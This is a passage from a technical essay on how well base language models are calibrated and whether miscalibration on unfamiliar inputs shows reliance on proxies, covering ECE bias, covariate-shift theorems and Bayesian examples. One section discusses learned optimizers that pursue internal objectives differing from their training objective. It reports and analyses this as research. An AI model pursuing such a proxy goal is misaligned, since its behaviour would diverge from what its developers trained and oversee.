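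The model may have been following its training data. If quiz writers mostly use "none of the above" as filler, a model that treated the prompt as an ordinary quiz would give that option a low probability. But the prompts contained solved examples in the new format. If (D) was originally correct about a quarter of the time, "none of the above" is correct in about a quarter of the examples. Five random examples would include no such case in 24% of prompts, and twenty would include none in only 0.3%. Kadavath and colleagues tried twenty examples, and it didn't help.

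The same 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when it judged single answers as true or false. If it judged the three remaining options to be 5%, 10% and 5% likely to be true, "none of the above" should get about 80%. The model therefore seems to have had much of the information it needed, but did not combine it when "none of the above" was an option.

### Common misconceptions

Kadavath and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Their large base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt included lettered options. Larger models did no worse than smaller ones, even though they might have been better at imitating popular mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, but they didn't test this.

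The two views are compatible because they concern different ways of obtaining an answer. Suppose someone asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers freely continues the text as people usually would, and many people would say yes. When the prompt lists the options, it already contains the correct answer, in words the model might rarely have produced itself. The format also resembles an exam, where answer keys tend to be right. Solved examples from TruthfulQA would make it even clearer that the correct answer is expected, since they would show that the popular answer is often wrong.

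The good result when the answer options are visible is therefore evidence that base models can distinguish misconceptions from facts, but it does not show how often they would repeat the misconceptions in their own words.

### The model's own text

Once a base model has written more than a few words, its input becomes unfamiliar because it includes the model's own writing, whereas in training people wrote all of the preceding text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* studied four families of models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, and found that base models become too uncertain as they write. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or the solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens.

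The models' log loss stayed about the same or fell slightly over the course of texts written by people, but their entropy kept rising over the course of texts they generated themselves. The models and the kinds of text were the same, so the difference must come from who wrote the preceding words.

The paper explains this with a simplified model that memorises $m$ words and goes off track whenever it produces one that it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

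$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, ten times as much training data reduces the chance by 54%. With $\alpha = 1.11$, the reduction is only about 20%, because more data also contains more rare words. The exponent $1/\alpha - 1$ is thus a prediction of how quickly the miscalibration should shrink as models and their training data grow together. The paper compares it with the exponents it fitted to real models of different sizes:

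| Texts | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

As predicted, models improve faster on code than on ordinary text, but with only three datasets, this could have other causes. The newer families also improve faster than the older ones on the same texts, which word frequencies can't explain. The paper suggests that the newer families' developers used cleaner and less varied data late in training.

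The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. With an exponent of −0.13, that increase in size would reduce the error on ordinary text by only about half. On code, an exponent of −0.35 would reduce the error by more than 80% for the same increase in size.

Rising entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the individual next-token probabilities are wrong. Once a story contains a senseless sentence, almost anything could follow, so a faithful predictor should be uncertain. The mistake may have been giving that sentence too much probability. The increase in uncertainty also resembles the drift towards a constant guess, but the study didn't measure whether the outputs approached token frequencies.

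Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduce the entropy, but they raise the log loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy even fell too low. The paper proves that this trade-off is avoidable in principle if one can predict, for each candidate token, how much entropy the rest of the text will have. The correction multiplies each token's probability $p$ by $p^{a} e^{-aH}$, where $H$ is this future entropy and $a$ is a constant fitted separately for each step, and then rescales. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, but one leads to a text with 200 nats of remaining entropy and the other to one with 210. With $a = 0.1$, their probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the model is less likely to choose the token that leads to more entropy. The full procedure is too slow to use, and because it need not lower the log loss, ordinary training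 does little to make a network learn it.

### A measure of self-knowledge trained on trivia

Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They added a new output to the model, known as a head, and fine-tuned the entire model along with it, so this does not test a base model's own probabilities.

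The researchers sampled 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so predicting two thirds gave the lowest log loss. P(IK), the predicted probability of "I know", was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. It was often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low, on arithmetic, LAMBADA (where the model completes a passage from a story), writing Python functions and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

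For the largest model, they published the AUROC (higher is better) and the Brier score (lower is better). "Four tasks" refers to a head trained on all of the tasks except GSM8K:

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
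| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong even better than it did on trivia, but its Brier score was worse. Its arithmetic scores were in nearly the right order but on the wrong scale, so mapping them to different probabilities could have corrected most of the error. On LAMBADA, the scores were uniformly low and barely distinguished the passages the model would complete correctly from the rest. The Brier score there was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Drift towards a constant guess at the model's average success rate on trivia would explain the low scores only if that rate had also been low.

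Training on four tasks fixed the calibration on LAMBADA. On GSM8K, which was still unfamiliar, it improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The same test can thus produce errors in either direction, depending on what else the head learned from. (The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should, because the model got most of the problems wrong and a low P(IK) was usually a safe guess.)

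Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. General difficulty would still predict the model's success well as long as the questions that are hard for most models are also hard for this one. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but the difference was small.

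P(IK) responded well to other changes. The head had seen only bare questions in training, but its scores rose when the prompt included a text containing the answer or a useful hint for a mathematics problem. It also responded appropriately to misleading hints. P(IK) transferred better to new tasks in larger models, both in calibration and in separating questions the model could answer from those it could not.

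### Later events and other languages

Forecasting tests a shift in time, because the answers didn't exist when the model was trained. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies EF-8B, a model that reasons before making a forecast. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained *probes*, small classifiers that use its internal activity to predict whether its forecast will be right.

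The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 even at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Their calibration depended on how they combined the activity at different positions in the text. Two designs separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, but one was consistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated. Both read the same activity, so the overconfidence came from the probe, not the model. Some of the errors in P(IK) may likewise come from its added head.

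*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses a multilingual version of MMLU to compare the calibration of answers read from different layers of a model. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in a late but not final layer (from layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3) and then got worse. This pattern appeared in all eight model families that the researchers analysed layer by layer. They suggest that the late intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that different languages share, so confidence estimates learned mainly from English also work there for other languages.

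If this is right, some of the miscalibration in other languages arises only in the last few layers, and the layers just before them gave better estimates. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the best of 32 layers owes part of its advantage to luck, and a layer can have a low calibration error while its answers are less informative. The comparison also includes Aya, an instruction-tuned family, so it isn't limited to base models.

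Neither study measures the probabilities that a base model gives to answers about events after its training data ends, or to answers in languages that are rare in that data. These probabilities would be the most direct evidence of how well calibrated base models are on unfamiliar inputs. A useful test would pair each such question with a similar one about earlier events or in a common language, so that a difference in calibration couldn't simply reflect a difference in the kind of question.

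## Whether a breakdown shows that a proxy was used

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found that a base model was well calibrated on earlier events but badly calibrated on later ones. Someone who suspects a proxy might argue as follows:

1. The model is calibrated on familiar inputs and miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones.
2. A faithful predictor that is calibrated on familiar inputs stays calibrated on unfamiliar ones.
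3. So the model is not a faithful predictor.
4. A model that is calibrated on familiar inputs without being a faithful predictor must be using a proxy.
5. So the model was using a proxy all along.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts the measurement but not the conclusion has to reject one of the two general claims, (2) or (4).

The claim that every unfaithful model uses a proxy is the easier one to fault. A bathroom scale may show nonsense above 150 kilograms and still measure weight accurately below that. Similarly, a network could estimate probabilities properly on familiar inputs but produce arbitrary ones elsewhere, because training didn't determine its output there. Such a network would be unfaithful without ever having used a proxy.

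The claim that faithful predictors stay calibrated is harder to dismiss, because something close to it is a theorem.

### Reweighting familiar inputs

Let $\eta(x)$ be the exact probability of an event given the input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives it. A pure covariate shift leaves $\eta(x)$ the same for every input. If $p$ is the old distribution of inputs and $q$ the new one, the shift multiplies the frequency of each input by a weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$.

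A model that gives the exact probabilities stays calibrated under every such reweighting. All the inputs to which it gives a probability of $v$ really do have a probability of $v$, so the event happens in a share $v$ of these cases however we mix them:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[Y \mid \eta(X) = v] = \mathbb{E}_q[\eta(X) \mid \eta(X) = v] = v.$$

No other model has this property. Suppose $f$ differs from $\eta$ on some inputs that do occur under $p$. Then there is a set $A$ of such inputs on which $f$ is always too low, or one on which it is always too high. If it is too low, let $q$ contain only the inputs in $A$, in their old proportions. Then

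$$\mathbb{E}_q[Y - f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_p[\eta(X) - f(X) \mid X \in A] > 0,$$

so the event happens more often than the model's average prediction. For a calibrated model the two are equal, so the model is not calibrated under $q$. The same argument with the sign reversed covers the case where $f$ is too high.

This is how a test with only history questions exposes the model that is calibrated on an even mixture of chemistry and history.

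The theorem is much less useful for real models, which are at best approximately calibrated. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that a model that stays nearly calibrated under a rich enough set of weights has nearly the lowest possible squared error after any of the corresponding shifts. But for a model that uses ten different probabilities, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible requires an average squared calibration gap of at most about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, which is too small for any experiment to measure.

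However, a model can stay calibrated under one particular shift without being exact. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibration carries over to a new distribution if the auditors include a good approximation of the importance weights.

### Exact probabilities and best estimates

If calibration breaks down under a pure covariate shift, the theorem proves that the model's probabilities were not exact. The model may still have been a faithful predictor, because a faithful predictor only has to give the best estimate it can from what it has learned, not the exact probability of every continuation.

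When the pressure is low, the barometer reader forecasts a 90% chance of rain. Suppose the wind on half of those days is from the west, and it always rains, while on the other half it is from the east, and it rains only 80% of the time. She can see the wind direction but has never learned that it matters. In a season when every low-pressure day has an east wind, her 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Pressure and wind still affect rain as they did before, and she is still giving her best estimate, but she is now overconfident by ten points.

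All evidence correlates with what we want to know, so in a sense even air pressure is a proxy for rain. In the sense that matters here, a model uses a proxy when it has learned something better but its output doesn't reflect it. Suppose a model gives most of its probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia because people mention Sydney more often. If it can tell in other contexts that the capital is Canberra, it is using a proxy. If it has never learned anything about Canberra, Sydney may be its best estimate. The calibration error looks the same in both cases, so showing that the model used a proxy requires evidence about what it knew.

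The theorem also requires $\eta(x)$ to stay the same. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, even probabilities that were exact under the old distribution become wrong, and as Wu and colleagues point out, no single predictor is then best everywhere. Finally, the weights must exist, and they don't for inputs that never occur under the old distribution. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), a paper on calibration guarantees, calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can be anything.

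### Two rules that fit the same data

A test for proxies would be most interesting on inputs that never occurred in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a training set of pictures in which shape and colour always go together, so nothing in the data shows which of them matters. In a small version of this, every training picture shows either a red square, labelled "yes", or a blue circle, labelled "no". The rules "yes to squares" and "yes to anything red" both fit these pictures. The test consists of 1,000 red circles.

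Suppose an ideal Bayesian, who updates her probabilities correctly as data come in, starts with even odds on the two rules. Both rules fit every training picture perfectly, so the odds are still even after training, and she gives each red circle a 50% chance of "yes". But only one rule is correct, so the 1,000 answers are either all "yes" or all "no". In both cases her calibration error is 0.5, the largest possible for someone who always says 50%. She has made no mistake, and no other forecast would have had a lower expected log loss given what she knew.

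A network trained on the same pictures might learn to classify by colour and give every red circle a 100% chance of "yes". Its calibration error is 0 if colour determines the answer and 1 if shape does. A researcher who compared the network's calibration with the Bayesian's in the world where colour determines the answer would conclude that the network estimates probabilities better, although its reliance on colour was right only by luck. Averaged over both worlds, both have a calibration error of 0.5. Log loss does distinguish them, because the Bayesian's loss is one bit per picture in either world, while the network's is zero in one world and infinite in the other.

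The Bayesian's 50% is calibrated over many problems of this kind, as long as each rule is correct in half of them. A test on red circles is a single draw from those problems, so her expected calibration error would stay at 50 points however many circles the test contained. If researchers pooled 20 independent problems, the error would fall to about 9 points, and with 100 it would fall to 4.

Similar problems arise when language models are tested on events that happened after their training data end. Suppose a model's training data end just before a close election, and researchers test it with 200 questions whose answers all depend on who won. If the model gives one candidate a 55% chance, it will get all 200 questions right or all 200 wrong, and its calibration error will be 45 or 55 points.

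Weaker dependence also matters. Suppose the outcomes of 1,000 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 because they all depend on some fact that the model couldn't have known. Together they carry about as much information about the model's average calibration as ten independent questions. The usual error bars, which treat the questions as independent, would then be about ten times too narrow.

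### What feedback would change

The Bayesian would do much better if someone told her the right answer after each picture. She would say 50% for the first red circle, learn which rule is correct, and get the other 999 right with full confidence. Her calibration error would be 0.05 percentage points.

This is an instance of a general theorem from the statistician Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster who learns each day whether yesterday's forecast came true, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any subset of days, such as those that follow a rainy day, as long as she or anyone else selects each day before its outcome is known.

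Without feedback, a Bayesian who regards a set of events as interchangeable can be certain of being calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. The red circles are interchangeable but strongly dependent. A base model in a calibration test resembles the forecaster without feedback, since its parameters stay fixed between questions. Solved examples in the prompt partly substitute for feedback.

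Dawid's theorem concerns what the forecaster herself expects, and her expectations may be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that no choice of starting probabilities guarantees calibration for every process that might generate the data. For any forecaster, one can construct a process in which the true chance of each event depends on her forecast but differs from it. So even with feedback, a breakdown may mean only that the data came from a kind of process she had considered impossible.

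### Evidence from several domains

One shift is only a single draw, so researchers can try to test several. Wald, Feder and colleagues make the best mathematical case for this in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021). They imagine a classifier that gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of being ill. In one hospital 85% of such patients are ill, and in another 95%. The difference suggests that the classifier may rely on a spurious correlation, such as, for lung cancer, a mark that technicians in some hospitals put on X-rays.

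"On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization" proves a guarantee for a simple setting, in which the classifier bases its prediction on a weighted sum of features that follow bell-shaped distributions. Some features have the same relation to the illness in every hospital, while the other $d$ features are unstable, meaning that their relation to the illness varies between hospitals. If the classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ hospitals, and these hospitals are sufficiently different from each other, it must give every unstable feature a weight of zero. It will then be calibrated in every other hospital of this kind. With 1,000 unstable features, the guarantee requires more than 2,000 hospitals. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, or whether there is one.

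This also has some practical support. On four datasets with realistic shifts, training or adjusting models to be calibrated in several domains improved their performance in domains they had not seen.

But these results let us infer from good calibration that a spurious correlation is absent, whereas the argument for a proxy requires inferring from bad calibration that one is present. The strength of that second inference depends on the type of miscalibration. If the classifier's 90% predictions came true 80% of the time in both hospitals, it would only be overconfident, and the same adjustment to its probabilities would correct it in both. The sharpening that reinforcement learning causes is largely of this kind. It would be better evidence of a proxy if those predictions came true at different rates in the two hospitals.

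Even so, a classifier that has too little information can also produce different frequencies. Suppose it uses whether patients smoke but not how much, and the smokers in one hospital smoke more than those in the other. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a 90% prediction would still come true at different rates in the two hospitals. Wald and colleagues would call this a spurious correlation, because their definition covers any output whose relation to the outcome changes between places. But smoking isn't a proxy here in the sense of something used in place of better knowledge.

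### Staying calibrated without knowing anything

A model can also stay calibrated on unfamiliar inputs without estimating anything about them, especially on multiple-choice tests. If a test's four options are in random order, each letter is correct about 25% of the time in every subject, including subjects that no training text mentions. A model that gives each letter 25% whenever it doesn't recognise a question is calibrated on all of these subjects, but it may still be using a proxy for the questions it does recognise. A model that drifts towards a constant guess could also stay calibrated, if the guess happened to match the frequencies in the new test. Good calibration on an unfamiliar test is therefore weak evidence that a model estimates probabilities faithfully, unless its answers are also clearly better than chance.

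There is some evidence that models can be well calibrated on familiar inputs while relying on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five older language models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. When the models sorted news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcuts by this definition, yet their calibration error was only about one point.

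Bihani and Rayz's study supports the claim that a low calibration error on familiar text doesn't rule out heavy reliance on keywords. They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures don't show this consistently. When sorting questions by type, BERT used shortcuts in 97% of cases and had a calibration error of 39 points, compared with 91% and 2 points for another model, BART. Their definition of a shortcut also includes words that are good evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review.

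All four combinations of method and result are therefore possible:

| | Calibrated on the new inputs | Miscalibrated on the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful predictor | The barometer reader, when low pressure becomes more common | The ideal Bayesian, when she sees red circles |
| Proxy user | A model that falls back on 25% for each letter when it doesn't recognise a question | A model that picks the most-mentioned city, when asked about countries like Australia |

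### How far a breakdown should change the odds

A breakdown can still be evidence of a proxy if proxy users break down more often than faithful predictors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a certain shift would break the calibration of 90% of proxy users and 60% of faithful predictors, and that the two kinds of model were equally likely to begin with. After a breakdown, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{breakdown})}{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{breakdown})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5.$$

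The probability that the model used a proxy rises only from 50% to 60%. If the model had stayed calibrated, the likelihood ratio would have been $0.1/0.4$, and the probability would have fallen to 20%. On these assumptions, staying calibrated under the shift is much stronger evidence against a proxy than breaking down is for one.

The result depends mostly on how often faithful predictors break down. Keeping the 90% for proxy users and the even starting odds:

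| Faithful predictors that break down | Probability of a proxy after a breakdown | Probability of a proxy if calibration survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

People who disagree about the argument may actually disagree about which row applies. A figure of 10% may be reasonable for a mild covariate shift among inputs that were common in training. Answers to questions about later events depend on each other and on facts the model could not have known, so 60% or more seems easier to defend for those questions.

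Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Five independent breakdowns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability of a proxy from 50% to 88%. But if all five have one cause, such as sharpening during post-training, together they provide little more evidence than one breakdown would.

A more specific hypothesis also helps. If a model counts how often cities appear with a country's name, it should be especially overconfident about countries like Australia. Suppose a model using this proxy would show that pattern 80% of the time, and a faithful predictor 10% of the time. Observing the pattern would then raise the probability that the model uses the proxy from 50% to 89%. The evidence here comes from which questions the model gets wrong, and the overall calibration error adds little.

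### Whether training would leave a proxy in place

People can also disagree about how likely a proxy was to begin with, depending on what they think training tends to produce. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that crude proxies should become less likely as models become more capable. They list nine things a language model might be doing internally, including pursuing proxies such as grammatical correctness. They find this plausible early in training but rule it out for models that can handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above, because "such proxies should eventually yield worse performance than actual prediction", and more training should then close that gap in performance.

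They also argue that prediction is a simple aim. A model needs extensive knowledge of the world to predict text well, whatever its aim. Once it has this knowledge, the additional aim of minimising log loss is "almost trivial to encode", so a proxy would be only slightly simpler.

This is a good argument against proxies that fail on ordinary text, since a model that relied only on grammar would make worse predictions in almost every paragraph. But for proxies that fail only on rare inputs, "eventually" may mean after a very long time, because errors on such inputs barely raise the average loss. The argument is therefore weakest for the unfamiliar inputs on which researchers would look for a breakdown.

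The 2023 paper also acknowledges that many different processes of writing, collecting and filtering would have produced the same training text. It compares such a process to a camera pointed at the world, and a model has to represent the camera as well as the world to predict the corpus. One model might in effect predict what appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and another what people write in general. Given the beginning of an article dated 2030, the two would make different predictions, even though neither is using a proxy.

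An earlier paper with the same first author, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), gives reasons to take proxies more seriously. It discusses trained models that themselves search for outputs that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective. In one of its examples, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in those mazes, so when the doors are blue, the agent may head for some other red object.

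Two of their arguments seem to apply to probabilities as well: training data usually fit many objectives besides the intended one, and a proxy can save computation. For example, people want food, which is much easier to pursue than a large number of descendants, and in the past eating helped people have descendants well enough. A language model has a limited amount of computation for each token, so a quantity that takes little computation, such as how familiar a phrase is, could be useful for the same reason. The 2019 paper also suggests that models may tend to start with proxies and move closer to the intended objective later, which is compatible with the 2023 argument.

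However, a model can use the frequency of a phrase as a proxy without having an objective. Hubinger and colleagues emphasise that whether a system pursues an objective depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't searching for ways to do so. Calibration tests measure only a model's outputs, so even conclusive evidence that the model used a proxy for probability would not show that it was pursuing a proxy goal.

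Some AI safety researchers object to the way both papers frame the question. They point out that a loss function is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and that one can't infer a goal from it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, but that could mean the next word in any text, in typical internet text from 2019, or in a random sample from its training data. These descriptions fit its training equally well, but they require different probabilities after a prompt that someone invents later. These researchers think it would be better to ask what the network computes and how training led to it.

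Others reply that a low loss on a wide range of texts is a reason to expect a low loss on new ones. They also find, informally, that they can predict GPT-3's behaviour quite well by asking what the best guess about its training text would be, given the information available to it. This is close to assuming that it is a faithful predictor. Even if one accepts this reply, the objection means that a researcher has to specify which text, or which facts about the world, a model's probabilities are supposed to describe before calling it unfaithful on an unfamiliar prompt.

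### Ability, prior and target

A model that uses no proxy can still break down because it lacks some ability, started from a different prior, or gives probabilities for something other than what the researcher is grading.

Lack of ability doesn't always harm calibration. A faithful predictor that can't multiply two long numbers should spread its probability over many answers. But calibration also requires some ability to judge how likely an answer is to be right, which a model may lack too. The base models that become underconfident when they reason step by step seem to have this problem, since they can't predict what answer their working will reach. More training or a larger network might help in such cases.

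A prior can cause errors even when a model's inferences from it are correct. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found this with image classifiers in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They averaged the predictions of many networks, weighting each network by its probability given the data and a prior over its parameters. This closely approximated ideal Bayesian inference. On ordinary test images, the averaged predictions were more than five percentage points more accurate than those of a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated images, they were right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

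They explain this with an example from pictures of handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black. Because the brightness of these pixels is zero, the training data contain no information about the weights that multiply it, and a correct Bayesian leaves those weights as random as they were under the prior. If noise lights up the corners in a test image, these random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the single network it produces ignores the noise. A prior that kept such weights small from the start made the Bayesian networks more robust. These results are about accuracy, but they show how a poor prior can cause errors that don't appear on familiar inputs. A Bayesian could correct many such errors with a few informative examples of the new kind of input.

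Such examples don't help in the same way if the model has a different target. A base model that gives a high probability to the popular answer about cracking knuckles may be correctly estimating what people write, and more text with the same misconception would only confirm its estimate.

Separating these explanations can narrow down what went wrong in a real experiment. Anthropic's base models chose "none of the above" too rarely, even when the prompt contained twenty solved examples. Suppose the reason was a prior belief that quiz writers use this option mostly as filler, so that it is correct only 5% of the time. If it is really correct 25% of the time, it will be the answer in five of a typical set of twenty examples. That result is about 90 times more probable at a rate of 25% than at 5%, so a Bayesian who began with odds of ten to one in favour of filler would end with odds of nine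 to one against it. A different prior could explain the models' behaviour only if it was very strong.

A different target is also an unlikely explanation, because the solved examples included the right answers. The largest model seems to have had the relevant knowledge, but it may have been unable to combine its judgements of the options before choosing a letter. Or it may have relied on a proxy, such as how much an option looks like a typical answer. Either would make it choose "none of the above" too rarely, so we can't tell from the calibration results which it was.

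## Measurement errors that look like a breakdown

A well-calibrated model can look miscalibrated because of how researchers calculate the error, choose the questions, grade the answers or read out the probabilities. Researchers need to rule out these problems before asking why a model's calibration broke down. Some of these problems get worse when a test moves from a large, established benchmark to a small new one, which can produce the same pattern that people take as a sign that the model relies on a proxy instead of estimating probabilities faithfully.

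### Noise in small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident on each of 25 questions. On average it gets 17.5 right, but with ordinary luck it may get 15 or 20, which is an accuracy of 60% or 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) counts either result as an error of ten points. Because it ignores the sign of the gap, good luck in one bin can't cancel bad luck in another. With $n$ questions in a bin and a confidence of $p$, chance alone produces an average gap of about

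$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

For 25 questions at 70%, this is 0.073. If all the bins in a test are like this one, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 7 points. The same formula gives these gaps, in percentage points, for other cases:

| Confidence | 25 questions per bin | 100 per bin | 1,000 per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

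A calibrated model should be less confident on questions it knows less about, and this also makes the measurement noisier. If its confidence falls from 90% on a familiar test with 1,000 questions per bin to 50% on an unfamiliar test with 25 questions per bin, its measured calibration error rises tenfold, even though it is perfectly calibrated on both tests.

*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) describes the same bias and mentions no known way to estimate the average absolute gap without it. It adds that the noise is unlikely to favour one calibration method over another, so comparisons between methods remain reliable. This is reasonable when all the methods are tested on the same questions, but it doesn't apply to comparing one model's results on two test sets of different sizes.

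Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers and generated artificial test sets from these curves, so they knew the true calibration error in every case. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they asked how many examples it takes to detect miscalibration while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above ten points showed up reliably. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, so these thresholds don't carry over exactly to the usual ECE.)

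The bias is easier to remove from squared gaps, because chance adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the squared gap on average, and one can estimate and subtract this amount. If the model gets 19 of the 25 questions right, the gap is six points and its square is 0.0036. The estimated contribution of chance is $0.76 \times 0.24 / 24 = 0.0076$, so the corrected value is −0.0040. A negative value in one bin is due to chance. If the average over all bins is close to zero or below it, the test gives no sign of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that this correction makes the number of questions needed grow in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number of bins itself.

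*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the bias by using separate data for two steps. For the average absolute gap, one can use half of the questions to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence, then measure the gap in that direction on the other half. A calibrated model scores zero on average because chance errors in the two halves are independent. The method underestimates real errors when it gets a direction wrong, which is safer than overestimating them when claiming a breakdown. For example, if a model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, learning the direction from 25 questions will give the wrong answer about 15% of the time, and the estimate will average 7 points instead of 10.

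Researchers who prefer the ordinary ECE can still estimate how much of it is noise. They can keep the model's confidences, replace the real outcomes with random ones drawn from those probabilities, and recalculate the ECE, repeating this a few thousand times. The results show what a perfectly calibrated model would have scored on a test of this size. Researchers can also compute the ECE on random subsets of the familiar test that are as small as the unfamiliar one. Both checks treat the questions as independent, so they underestimate the noise when questions share a cause, such as the result of an election.

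### Bins, smoothing and pooled groups

Binning can also hide errors. In a bin from 80% to 100%, for example, half of the predictions might be at 82% and come true 92% of the time, while the other half are at 98% and come true 88% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy would both be 90%, so the bin would add nothing to the ECE, even though both halves are off by ten points. More bins would reveal this, but each would contain fewer questions, which increases the noise.

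Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than bins of equal width. When the widths are equal, most of a confident model's predictions fall into the top bin, which leaves the other bins nearly empty and noisy. They also propose adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A dip would usually be noise, since a reasonable model's accuracy should rise with its confidence. The usual ECE identified the best of three recalibration methods for three of ten image classifiers, and the new rule did so for seven.

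Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a bell-shaped weighting curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[K_\sigma(t, f)\,(y - f)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

Here $f$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. At each point $t$ on the scale from 0 to 1, the formula averages the errors $y - f$, giving the most weight to predictions close to $t$, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages. Because there are no bins, a tiny change in a prediction can no longer make the result jump by moving the prediction from one bin to another.

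The width still matters, but Błasiok and Nakkiran choose it by a fixed rule. A wider curve never gives a larger error, so there is exactly one width at which the error equals the width, and that number is the SmoothECE. If a width of 0.02 gives an error of 0.06 and a width of 0.05 gives an error of 0.05, the SmoothECE is 0.05. They prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \mathrm{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d},$$

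where $d$ is, roughly, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. A SmoothECE of 0.05 therefore means that $d$ is at most 0.1, but it could be as small as 0.0006.

In one of their examples, an ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the SmoothECE for the same predictions is 0.138, so switching measures between two tests could create a difference of a few points. The rule for choosing the smoothing width also affects the result. When the fixed width of 0.05 that Nakkiran and colleagues used gives an error of 0.02, the automatic rule would have given a narrower width and an error between 0.02 and 0.05. Their base models still look well calibrated at the upper end of that range, but their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the automatic rule.

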